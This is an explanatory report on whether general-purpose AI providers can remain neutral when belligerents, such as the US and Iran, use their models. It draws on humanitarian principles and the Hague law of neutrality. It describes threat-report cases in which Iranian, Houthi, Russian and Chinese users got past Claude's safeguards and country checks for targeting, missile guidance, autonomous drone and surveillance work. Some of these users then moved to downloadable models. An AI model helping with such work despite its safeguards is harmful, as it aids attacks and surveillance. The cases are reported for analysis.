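# Can general-purpose AI providers stay neutral when warring parties use their models?

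## What neutrality and impartiality ask of anyone in a war

In 2026 the American armed forces and a user linked to Iran both used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to find targets on the other side. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. In September Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Iran-linked user had compiled "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces with Claude's help. It is unclear whether any Iranian operation used them, according to *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), by the news agency IANS.

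When both warring parties use the same company's product, each has reason to ask whose side the company is on. Relief organisations have faced that question since the 1860s and have worked out a fairly detailed answer, so their principles are a sensible place to start.

A general-purpose AI provider is a company that develops or hosts an AI model usable for many tasks and offers it to many customers. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The same model can draft letters, write software, summarise medical papers and sort intelligence reports, so it is hard to tell from the product alone how a customer is using it.

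A provider's power over how its general-purpose model is used depends on how the model reaches its users. People who use the provider's own service hold accounts that the provider can close, and Anthropic closed the one behind the naval handbooks. When a cloud company or contractor has built the model into its own system, users deal with that intermediary. American officers worked with Claude inside Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon would keep Claude there until a replacement was ready.

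Downloaded weights are the third route. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, anyone can copy and run it without the developer's further involvement, so the developer has no account to close. A case from Mali shows how little a provider can do about software that runs on someone else's machines. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The ban had no effect on the finished platform, because it ran on other models installed on the customer's premises.

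Relief agencies buy from the same market. Haas (2025) writes in *How AI learns, and what it misses* that most of them build no advanced AI of their own and often rely on outside models. She names Palantir among the data partners that may also serve other kinds of client, and she warns that data collected for relief work could be used for military purposes or surveillance. An agency can therefore follow all its own rules and still look partisan because of its supplier.

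### The four humanitarian principles

The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement works under seven Fundamental Principles, which its international conference proclaimed in Vienna in 1965. Relief organisations generally have adopted four of them, known as the humanitarian principles: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. In *Sixty years on*, Krähenbühl (2025) notes that organisations interpret these four differently. He is director-general of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that visits prisoners and brings aid across front lines.

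Humanity is the purpose: to prevent and relieve suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means making no distinction by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion, and treating the most urgent cases first. Under the principle of neutrality the Red Cross "may not take sides in hostilities", and it also stays out of political, racial, religious and ideological controversies. Independence has a qualification built in. Each country's National Society helps its government with humanitarian work and obeys the country's laws, yet it must keep enough autonomy to act on the principles at all times. (In the Hague Conventions of 1907, neutrality has another sense: it is the position of a state that stays out of other states' wars.)

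The four principles do not have equal standing. Jean Pictet, the ICRC lawyer whose earlier book was the source of the Vienna text, treats humanity and impartiality as ends in his commentary, *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*. He treats neutrality and independence as means of earning the confidence that the work depends on.

Pictet illustrates impartiality with a story from the end of the Second World War. Soldiers reconquering their own country reached a small town, and their commander asked the woman who ran the hospital to take in his wounded. She told him it was full of enemy wounded. When he told her to put them out, she said he would do so over her dead body and stood in the doorway until he moved on. Pictet adds that if some patients had been only lightly hurt, she could have kept the worst cases from both armies and sent the others, of either nationality, to the next town.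 The duty to care for enemy wounded goes back to the Geneva Convention of 1864, but according to Alternatives Humanitaires, the 1864 clause required nothing more. The rule that help should match need came some seventy-five years later.

Nothing in the story shows that the woman was neutral, and she may have wanted her own army to win. She was impartial because she refused to sort patients by uniform. Impartiality is about how people in need are treated, and neutrality is about staying out of the warring parties' quarrel. Pictet says that a neutral person declines to judge between the parties, while an impartial one judges by rules laid down beforehand. A person can also be neutral without being impartial. Pictet's example of a neutral person is the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who takes no side and walks past the injured man without helping.

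### Why relief organisations stay neutral, and what it costs them

Fiona Terry's defence of neutrality in *Taking action, not sides* (2022) is useful because she once opposed it. Some twenty years earlier she had urged Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical relief organisation, to remove neutrality from its charter. She argued that it put oppressors and victims on the same footing and ratified the law of the strongest. She cited Bosnian Muslims who, in the 1990s, wanted weapons and said that food and medicine "only allow us to die in good health". Working for the ICRC in Myanmar, and then studying its practice in Sudan and Afghanistan for two years, changed her mind. She now calls neutrality an "operational posture", not a moral judgement of the parties.

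A neutral posture helps humanitarian workers get through roadblocks and across front lines. During the genocide in Rwanda, Philippe Gaillard, the head of the ICRC team in Kigali, drove out daily to look for survivors and had to bring them back through militia roadblocks. He sat down with the killers at each one and talked politely, and sometimes they let the ambulance through. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on its neutrality, in May 2025 the parties to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo jointly asked it to move 1,359 disarmed Congolese soldiers, with their families, from Goma to Kinshasa, nearly 2,000 kilometres across an active front. The ICRC believes neither side would have given that job to an organisation it thought partisan.

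The ICRC generally does not publicly denounce particular crimes by particular belligerents, because it would lose both its neutrality and its access if it judged them publicly. Instead, it raises violations confidentially with those responsible. It does speak out when confidential talks have repeatedly failed, when violations are serious and continuing, or when publicity may help the victims.

The worst case for this policy is the Second World War. In *Dialogue with the past*, an address he gave as an ICRC director, François Bugnion recounts that senior ICRC officials knew of the genocide of the Jews by the summer of 1942. The Committee had drafted a public appeal on the conduct of the war, which included the deportation and massacre of civilians as one of its four points, but decided on 14 October 1942 not to publish it. Members thought an appeal would change nothing and feared for the work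 they could still do for prisoners of war. They also feared embarrassing Switzerland, and Philipp Etter, who sat both on the Committee and in the Swiss government, intervened and helped to tip the decision. Bugnion thinks the timidity of the ICRC's private protests weighs more heavily against it than the lack of a public one. In *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (2006), the ICRC's governing Assembly accepted that the Red Cross as a whole had failed and that the failure weighed most heavily on the ICRC.

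MSF drew a different lesson. In its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize speech, it rejected the idea that humanitarian action requires silence, saying "we know that silence can certainly kill" (MSF, 2024). It still kept neutrality in its charter, so the disagreement is over how much silence neutrality requires.

Terry's defence of neutrality depends on the access it provides, so the argument weakens where neutrality provides little or none. In 1942 the ICRC kept quiet and got almost no access to the extermination camps, though it did keep its work for prisoners of war. A company that wants to call itself neutral likewise has to be able to say which people its neutrality enables it to reach, because, as Pictet concedes, neutrality has no moral value by itself.

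### Four tests for a provider

The Red Cross texts were written for relief organisations, and a business cannot adopt them in full. The fifth of the seven principles, voluntary service, rules out any desire for gain, which excludes every commercial AI company. The four humanitarian principles have no such rule and can be turned into questions about a company's conduct. The arrangement below is this report's own; neither the ICRC nor any court uses it.

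- Abstention: the provider takes no part in the fighting, on either side.
- Equal terms: each warring party, and the people living under it, gets the same access under the same rules.
- Independence: the provider is able to refuse its own government.
- Service by need: where the provider helps people caught up in the war, it puts the most urgent need first, whichever side they are on.

Abstention comes from the ban on taking sides in hostilities. Pictet reads this ban to mean that medical staff must not interfere in war operations, directly or indirectly. On that reading, supplying an army through a contractor would not excuse a provider. The idea of equal terms is modelled on the ICRC, which treats governments and armed groups as equals, offers no opinion on their legitimacy and talks to all of them.

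Both tests are needed because it is possible to pass one and fail the other. An arms dealer who sells to both armies at one price satisfies equal terms but fails abstention by arming both sides. A company that keeps out of the fighting but closes its ordinary service to one side's civilians passes abstention but fails equal terms. Passing both leaves a provider little choice but to refuse combat work to everyone and keep everything else open to everyone.

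An independent organisation can refuse when its government wants it to act against its principles, though it still obeys the law, as National Societies do. Money matters here as much as orders. Pictet warns against interference through "the giving or withholding of money", which a government can use if it is a large customer. Independence belongs on the list of tests because an organisation can be sincere about its neutrality and still yield to the state where it is based, as Etter's part in the decision of 1942 shows.

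The test of serving people according to need comes from impartiality, and it is the only test that concerns the people who suffer in the war rather than those who wage it. A provider could give its model free to every hospital in both countries while its engineers tuned a targeting system for one of the armies. It would be impartial in its charity but not neutral. Providers can also meet the tests to different degrees. Pictet admitted that a substantial number of National Societies fell far short of the principles, and it would be odd to hold software companies to a standard that the Red Cross treats partly as an ideal.

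Suppose a relief agency runs a surgical hospital near a front line, and after a battle it receives sixty wounded soldiers from the northern army and twenty from the southern. A northern officer asks to put an observation post on the roof, which is Pictet's own example of a serious breach, and to be told what the southern patients have said about their positions. The agency refuses both requests, so it meets the requirement of abstention. It offers both armies equal terms: no weapons on the wards, safe passage for ambulances, and news to the families. The surgeons operate in order of urgency, and because most of the worst wounds are northern, they spend most of the first night on northern soldiers. The result is unequal, but the same rule applied to everyone, and service by need requires that result. The agency's home government, an ally of the north, then tells it to send the southern patients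 away or lose its grant. If the agency can refuse and keep working, it is independent.

A soldier who recovers may fight again, so the surgeons who treated him have in a sense strengthened an army. This objection to treating medical care as neutral matters more for AI companies than for hospitals. Pictet replies that humanitarian help must never count as interference in the conflict, and states accepted this in the Geneva Conventions when they agreed to respect those who care for the wounded. They have made no such agreement about AI models. Surgeons are protected because of the kind of work they do, but a model that summarizes case notes in a hospital could also rank targets at a headquarters. Whether its provider stays out of the war therefore depends on what its customers do.

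### Neutrality and protection from attack

Whether an army may lawfully attack a person or a building is a separate question, which falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Pictet warns against confusing IHL, which regulates how states treat their enemies, with the Red Cross principles, which guide a private institution. Diakonia's *Basic principles of IHL* lists the distinction between civilians and combatants first. Attackers may aim at combatants but not at civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Similarly, the only objects they may target are military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Companies are protected by default. An ICRC brochure for businesses explains that IHL protects their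 assets, and also their personnel, provided they take no direct part in the fighting.

Civilians do not have to be neutral under this scheme. They may vote for the war, cheer the army and send it money, and the enemy still may not target them. Medical staff are under a stricter rule, because they receive special protection and in return must commit no act harmful to the enemy. An AI company is not bound by that rule, and its employees would remain civilians even if it failed all four tests. Passing them would not protect a company building that an army had put to military use, because the definition of a military objective does not depend on the owner's neutrality.

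## What the law of neutrality says about private companies

The humanitarian principles bind only the organisations that adopt them. The law of neutrality is backed by treaties, but it binds states, and it affects a company mainly through the government of the country where the company operates.

Most of the rules on private firms are in Hague Convention V, on land warfare, published by the ICRC as *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). It covers wars between states, and Article 20 says it applies only if every belligerent has joined the treaty. If any has not, its rules apply only as far as they are customary law, which binds states because they have long acted on it as law. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) follows most writers in treating the Convention as largely a record of custom.

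### Arms, cables and equal treatment

Article 7 does not require a neutral state to stop private companies in its territory from exporting arms, or anything else an army or fleet can use, to either side. But Article 6 of a companion treaty on naval war, Hague Convention XIII, forbids the state itself to supply a belligerent with "war material of any kind whatever", directly or indirectly, and lawyers commonly apply that ban to land war as well.

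Under Article 8, a neutral state need not restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph or telephone cables or wireless apparatus, whether the state or a private company owns them.

Under Article 9, a neutral state that restricts exports or the use of cables must apply the restrictions impartially to both belligerents. It must also ensure that companies and individuals who own cables or wireless apparatus observe "the same obligation". A cable company in a neutral country therefore may not carry one army's messages and refuse the other's. If it does, the army it refused has a complaint against the company's government. The duty on private owners does not extend to firms that sell arms, so a gun maker may sell to only one side.

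A rule that applies equally to both sides can still favour one of them, as American practice in the First World War shows. Cordey and Kohler (2021) recount in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* that in 1914 the United States, then neutral, barred "unneutral" wireless messages from its territory and forbade senders to use codes. This complied with Article 9, but it hurt Germany far more than Britain, because Britain had cut Germany's only transatlantic cable and still had a secure line of its own. An AI company that bans targeting work for everyone is in a similar position, because the ban most hurts an army with no good model of its own.

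### One model service, two readings

Suppose two states, North and South, are at war. A company in a third country, at peace with both, runs a general-purpose model on servers in that country. Both armies buy access through its ordinary commercial service and use the model to sort intelligence reports. The treaties of 1907 do not mention such a product, so a lawyer has to decide which of the things they do mention it most resembles.

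If the service counts as a cable, Article 8 applies, and the company's government may let both armies use the model, even to plan attacks. The government may also restrict military use, but only for both armies. The company has the same duty of impartiality, which its government must enforce. The company could ban targeting work for both armies or allow it for both, but it could not close South's accounts and leave North's open.

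Article 3 also forbids a belligerent to set up its own apparatus on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. Nor may it use, for purely military purposes, such an installation that it built there before the war and never opened to public messages. If North installed servers in the neutral country to run the model for its army alone, the neutral government would probably have to shut them down. A service open to any customer does not raise this problem.

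Unlike a telegraph cable, which only delivers the sender's message, an AI model produces something new, such as a ranked list of targets. Telegraph companies also carried messages that they could not read. In 1916 President Wilson let the German embassy send coded messages over the American transatlantic cable, and in 1917 the British deciphered one of them, the Zimmermann telegram, which promised Mexico support if it tried to retake territory from the United States. An AI company's servers normally process requests in readable form, so the company can find out much more easily what an army is doing with its service.

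If the service counts as war material, the government may not supply it to either army, for example by paying for North's subscription. The company may still sell it under Article 7. It may also sell to North alone, because the duty of impartiality in Article 9 applies only to private owners of communications equipment. The company is therefore freer to take sides if its service is classed as war material than if it is classed as a cable.

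That freedom has limits, which depend on how closely the company works with a government. According to Nicholas Tsagourias, an international lawyer at Sheffield, in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Neutrality, Cyber Recruitment, and Cyber Assistance to Ukraine* (2022), if a neutral company accepts a belligerent's order for malware to attack a particular enemy system, the neutral state has to try to prevent the delivery, as far as it has the knowledge and the means. By analogy, North could buy the standard model on the open market, but the neutral government would have to try to prevent delivery if it learned that North had ordered a version tuned to find South's radars.

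Tang thinks that Article 7 protects only a government's inaction, so a government that facilitates or endorses a private sale becomes an indirect supplier and breaches the ban on supplying war material. Tsagourias thinks that export licensing also makes a private sale governmental, because export controls serve public purposes. The state would then have to forbid the sale of anything that counts as prohibited war material. Tang does not think that regulation by itself shows partiality, although knowingly allowing a military sale might. On Tsagourias's view, a government that began licensing AI exports in order to control them could end up more responsible for the sales than one that ignored them.

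### Neutral persons

Under Article 16 of the Convention, individuals also count as neutrals if they are nationals of a state that takes no part in the war. Under Article 17, a neutral loses the benefit of that status by committing hostile acts against a belligerent, or acts in favour of one, such as enlisting in its army. The belligerent he has acted against may then treat him as severely as it would an enemy national for the same act, but no more so. Losing neutral status is separate from losing protection from attack, which depends on IHL.

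Article 18 lists conduct that does not count as favouring a belligerent. A neutral person may provide supplies or loans to one side, provided that he does not live in the other side's territory or territory it occupies, and that the supplies do not come from there. A merchant who meets these conditions can therefore sell to one army throughout the war and stay neutral. A neutral person may also perform services in police or civil administration.

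Article 18 gives less protection to anyone who works for an army, because the only services it lists are civilian. Access to a standard model might count as a supply. But engineers who work in North's headquarters and adapt the model to its operations are providing a military service, and Article 18 would not protect them.

An American provider could not claim neutral status in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States was a belligerent, so its nationals were not neutrals under Article 16, whatever their conduct. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, however, Tang classes the United States as a third state, so an American could in principle be a neutral person there.

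It is doubtful that a company can be a neutral person, because Articles 16 to 18 refer to nationals and persons, whereas Article 9 names companies expressly. Even if a company can qualify, its status would depend on its nationality, and the Convention has no test for the nationality of a firm with headquarters in California and a subsidiary in a country at peace. Employees are easier to classify. A Swiss engineer at an American provider would be a neutral person as long as Switzerland stayed out of the war and the engineer did nothing to lose that status.

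### Whether the rules reach data and cloud services

Lawyers also disagree about whether either of the two readings in the example is right. Tsagourias defines war material narrowly. In principle, his definition includes hardware and software meant for conducting hostilities, but it generally excludes services such as maintenance. He reads state practice as narrowing the ban further, to items such as lethal cyber weapons, and treats the sale of ordinary data as a private transaction that the law does not restrict. On this view, most of what a general-purpose AI provider sells falls outside the ban.

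Tang would ask instead what effect the item could have on the war. Malware, intelligence and AI tools for drone targeting or battlefield analysis could qualify. Cloud contracts could too, because they often include computing power that can help with targeting and surveillance. Tang concludes that the United States probably breached the law of neutrality when it endorsed Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine about Russian cyberattacks, but that it could probably justify the breach as a response to Russia's own violations.

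Tang's historical evidence is mixed. France's contraband list for 1939–40 included means of communication, maps and papers, but such a list sets out what a belligerent claims the right to seize, which is not necessarily what a neutral must refuse to supply. The Swiss "colonels affair" of the First World War is better evidence that supplying information alone can breach neutrality. Two colonels regularly passed daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers, the alliance led by Germany, and a Swiss military court found a breach of neutrality. But the colonels were officers of the state, so the case does not show what a private firm may sell.

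Tang also cites Switzerland's War Material Act, which defines war material as equipment that is designed or modified for combat and that civilians do not generally use. Under that definition, a general-purpose model would be exempt but a version tuned for targeting might not be, which is close to the line Tsagourias draws.

Jacqueline Van De Velde argues for a stricter rule in a chapter of *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), published by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE. In her view, neutral states must ensure that their companies treat belligerents impartially when they export data and digital tools. A government might review each belligerent's request and block or delay any that would favour one side. This would be the most useful rule for anyone who wants AI companies to be even-handed, but it goes beyond the treaty text. Article 9 puts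 the duty only on private owners of cables and wireless apparatus, and under Article 7 neutral states do not have to stop exports.

States have done little to settle the matter. When Cordey and Kohler surveyed official positions in 2021, only six states had addressed neutrality in cyberspace, all superficially, and no state practice was publicly known. They also point out that most countries ran the telegraph and telephone as state monopolies in 1907. A government could easily keep a network it owned impartial, but it has far less control over a private model service with millions of users.

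Even the penalty for a breach is uncertain. Van De Velde thinks a belligerent may take countermeasures, possibly including force, against a state that fails to keep its companies impartial. Tang replies that the UN Charter now rules out force, which leaves diplomatic protest or a claim before an international court.

### Favouring the victim of aggression

The duty to treat both sides alike dates from a time when states could lawfully go to war. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids them to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Some lawyers conclude that third states may now discriminate against an aggressor while otherwise remaining neutral, a position called qualified neutrality. Michael Schmitt and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg have defended it in the context of the war in Ukraine. The argument is strongest when the aggressor is obvious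 but a veto stops the Security Council from acting, as happened after Russia's invasion in 2022, because equal treatment would then leave the victim to face a stronger army without help.

Tang distinguishes this from optional neutrality, which Evelyne Schmid and Rebecca Ingber favour. They argue that a state need not be neutral and may help the victim without joining the war, so it does not need a special exception from neutral duties. Ingber warned in 2025 that uncertainty about the old law is dangerous because governments can use it to excuse either inaction or force. Tang defends the traditional position that every state outside a war must be neutral unless the Charter or another legal justification releases it.

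The main objection to favouring the victim is that third states have to decide who the victim is. Cordey and Kohler quote a reminder that both sides claimed self-defence in the Falklands war and the Iran–Iraq war. They note that some lawyers would therefore limit qualified neutrality to cases where the Security Council has named the aggressor. That would exclude almost any war in which a permanent member is fighting, since that member could veto the decision.

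State practice since 2022 supports both camps. Many Western governments have openly armed Ukraine, but when the European Union financed lethal aid, Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on grounds of neutrality, although they opposed the invasion. The legal scholar Joanna Jarose, whom Tang cites, found that only a fraction of states had adopted qualified neutrality, while Africa, Central America and most of Asia stayed strictly neutral. The governments that sent weapons mostly spoke of Ukraine's right to defend itself and did not claim that the law of neutrality had changed. Practice becomes custom only when states act in the belief that the law allows or requires it, so Tang's reading seems stronger for now, though it depends heavily on what governments chose not to say. Tang would still let a state help the victim of the gravest violations, as a proportionate countermeasure.

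The dispute between qualified neutrality and the traditional rule determines what the company's government may order it to do. If North started the war by invading, qualified neutrality would let the government order the company to cut off North and keep serving South, even if the model counts as a cable. Under the traditional rule, that order would breach Article 9 unless the government could justify it as a countermeasure.

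### Which of the four tests the law supports

Of the four tests for a provider, the law of neutrality most supports equal terms. But it binds companies to equal terms only through their governments, and only if they resemble cable owners. It protects the belligerents' access and does not mention the civilians living under them. The law requires neutral states to abstain, but Articles 7 and 18 leave private suppliers free to sell to an army.

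The Convention has no provision on company independence. It relies on neutral governments to control their companies where necessary, and a company that could defy its government would make Article 9 harder to enforce. The Convention also has no provision on service according to need. The nearest provisions let a neutral state allow the sick and wounded of both armies to cross its territory, but they put no duty on private firms.

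## Who each provider lets in, and who gets in anyway

Whether warring parties can use a hosted model on equal terms depends heavily on which countries are fighting, because users must pass several checks before and after opening an account. Governments impose some of these checks and the provider adds the rest.

### The checks on the way to an account

Sanctions and export law are the first limits on whom a provider can serve. American sanctions forbid most business with Iran, so an American company could not lawfully sell its model to both sides in the 2026 war. Export controls can reach much further. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied them to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check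 nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The suspension also cut off civilian users in countries at war, such as hospitals in Ukraine. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, four days after it had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users.

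Even where the law allows a sale, providers limit access to their own lists of supported countries. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use its developer service, or offer it to others, from anywhere not on its list. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to its policy on supported regions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave China off their lists, although the United States has no general embargo on it.

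A Chinese company can get around a list of unsupported countries by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that gap by excluding any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called this the first such rule at a major American AI company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel firms they control to share data or help intelligence services. It also said that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests". A neutral company might share the security concern about compulsion, but aiming to serve US and allied interests is taking a side.

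Providers enforce these rules by looking for signs of where a user is. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, paying with a method from an unsupported country leads to a block, and a traveller who has connected from such a country may still get an error after coming home. Anthropic asks some users for an identity document. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that suspicious activity or the use of functions that need extra trust can trigger the request. After sign-up, automated classifiers screen users' requests, and investigators examine accounts that look dangerous. The investigators can close an account and pass on what they have learned about its owner.

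### Four providers compared

The table compares OpenAI's and Google's lists for developers, as of June 2026, with Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as of April. The Chinese provider is Hangzhou-based DeepSeek (2026), whose terms date from March.

| Country | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No country list |
| Ukraine | Listed, "with certain exceptions" | Listed | Listed | No country list |
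| Iran | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No country list, but no use in countries under comprehensive sanctions |
| Israel | Listed | Listed | Listed | No country list |
| China | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Home country |

OpenAI's exceptions in Ukraine are presumably the Russian-occupied areas under American sanctions. Google points developers in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, so it may still sell there.

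DeepSeek makes its users solely responsible for obeying whatever export and sanctions laws apply to them, and forbids them to use the service in, or for the benefit of, a comprehensively sanctioned country. Iran is under comprehensive American sanctions, but a Chinese company and an Iranian user might well dispute that American law applies to them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which cover users in mainland China, have similar sanctions rules and also prohibit use for any military-related purpose.

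In the Russia-Ukraine and Iran wars, the three American providers serve people on only one side. Their lists of supported countries are more even-handed elsewhere. All three include both Israel and Palestine, although American sanctions still rule out dealings with Hamas. OpenAI and Google list Sudan, Yemen, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, so they offer their services to people on both sides of those countries' recent civil wars or insurgencies. Anthropic lists none of the four. Serving neither side of Sudan's war meets the standard of equal terms, but it also shuts out Sudanese clinics and relief workers, so the standard of service by need would favour the longer lists.

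### The users Anthropic caught

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes in detail people who got past the checks and whose activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's own investigators chose notable cases over typical ones, so the report is a poor guide to how often users from any particular country misuse Claude. All the weapons and surveillance cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

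The Iran-linked user behind the naval handbooks worked from public material. With Claude's help, the user built software to collect it and to identify and track American ships in the region. The results included a roster of US personnel, drawn from captions on published military photographs, and the transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft. The user also had scripts for searching commercial satellite images and an inventory of public websites that reveal naval movements, and catalogued known vulnerabilities in ships' satellite terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial controls.

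Anthropic did not name an agency behind the account, but the user was probably a state employee or contractor, because they were also using it to develop software for Iranian state systems. That work included parts of a surveillance platform that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile-phone identifiers. Anthropic closed the account, built detections for similar activity and shared what it knew with government authorities.

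Experts in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) agreed with its headline. But a patient analyst could have compiled much of this material by hand, and AI probably helped mainly by saving time and labour. That would fit what Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, published two months before the disclosure. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concluded that AI had sped up methods Iran already used, and that nobody had independently confirmed Iranian use of AI on the battlefield.

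Other Iranian users used Claude to surveil their compatriots. Anthropic closed sixteen accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web front end for a case-management system with files on people's beliefs and criminal records, and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software. A separate Iran-linked user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

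These cases are evidence that country lists do a poor job of keeping a state out. A doctor in Isfahan who respects Anthropic's terms goes without Claude, while Iranian security units had access until investigators noticed. The lists do make access less reliable for such units and give Anthropic grounds to close an account without first proving any other misuse, but they mostly burden people who obey them.

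A cell in northern Yemen, where the Iran-backed Houthi movement controls most of the territory, used Claude in place of software engineers to write code that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon. It closed the accounts and shared threat information with public- and private-sector partners, but the cell already had simulation tools that run offline.

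A small freelance team in Russia set out to build a swarm of autonomous kamikaze drones. A small language model aboard each drone was to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The design let it select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. The team trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and used a point in Donetsk Oblast as its demonstration target. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had run the software in simulation and loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards. Team members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and others, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts in the group were used only for ordinary freelance work.

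In the other Russian weapons case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European-made goods and to draft requests that hid the end users. The goods included German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and several thousand space-grade solar wafers. Most of the manager's work with Claude was clerical, and a single request for a price quote looks much like any other. Anthropic closed the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

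The Malian surveillance platform was much larger than any of these. The consultant who designed it was banned too late to affect it. It was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the platform could produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without one.

Anthropic says it informed government authorities about the naval case and public- and private-sector partners about the Yemeni one. For the Malian consultant and the Russian drone team, it reports bans and better safeguards but mentions no specific referral.

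Other providers have found Iranian users too. According to Recorded Future, OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked hacking persona, had used ChatGPT to research the controllers that run industrial equipment. Google reported in February 2026 that another Iranian group had used Gemini to write and debug hacking tools, and had given it a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. During the war, a newer group reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases in an attack on an American vehicle-tracking service. These cyber operations are only loosely comparable to missile guidance or ship tracking, but they suggest that Iranian operators use whichever American models they can access.

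### Customer and intruder

American officers used Claude as customers, through a contractor, and the Iran-linked user got access without permission, but they were doing similar work. Warships are military objectives, and international humanitarian law does not forbid an enemy from tracking them through public sources. An American analyst who compiled the same kind of handbook on Iran's navy would have been doing ordinary intelligence work.

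The difference continued after misuse was discovered. In June, Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government of significant misuse patterns and giving it threat reports before publication. In a war between the United States and Iran, the US government can therefore learn what Iran has been asking an American company's model, while Iran gets no such reports about American use. Abstention would require the company to keep such findings to itself, as the surgical hospital did with what its southern patients had said.

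It is hard to imagine any company ignoring a user who is trying to help sink ships, and the duty to warn people in danger is a serious argument for reporting one. But closing the account ends the company's part in the attack, while passing on its findings gives one side intelligence about the other. A provider could share only warnings that protect people from immediate harm, though these would be hard to distinguish from military intelligence when the people in danger are sailors on a warship.

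Anthropic has also acted against Iran's opponents. In June 2026 it banned an account that it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, which was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It removed a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network had impersonated an activist and compiled dossiers on people inside the country. Anthropic also banned an influence operation that it traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. These cases are some evidence of impartial enforcement, because Anthropic applied its rules on surveillance and deception to both sides. The asymmetry comes mainly from its country rules and its reporting to governments.

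A Chinese provider would probably produce the reverse asymmetry. Chinese law governs DeepSeek's terms, under which the company records suspected illegal activity, reports it to the authorities and cooperates with their investigations. In a war involving China, a foreign officer probing Chinese defences through DeepSeek would be the intruder.

Users may not know whose model they are using. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of silently forwarding customers' requests to Claude and showing the answers as Kimi's own. One set of forwarded requests contained live credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. If Anthropic is right, a Russian user who had chosen a Chinese service unknowingly sent those credentials to an American company.

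### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described users who moved to open-source models after Claude's safeguards or bans caused them too much friction. Others use open and closed models at once. Anthropic caught a Chinese defence researcher with links to the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) using Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Midway through the work, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The software was also connected to a model on the researcher's own internal network, and Anthropic could not switch that model off.

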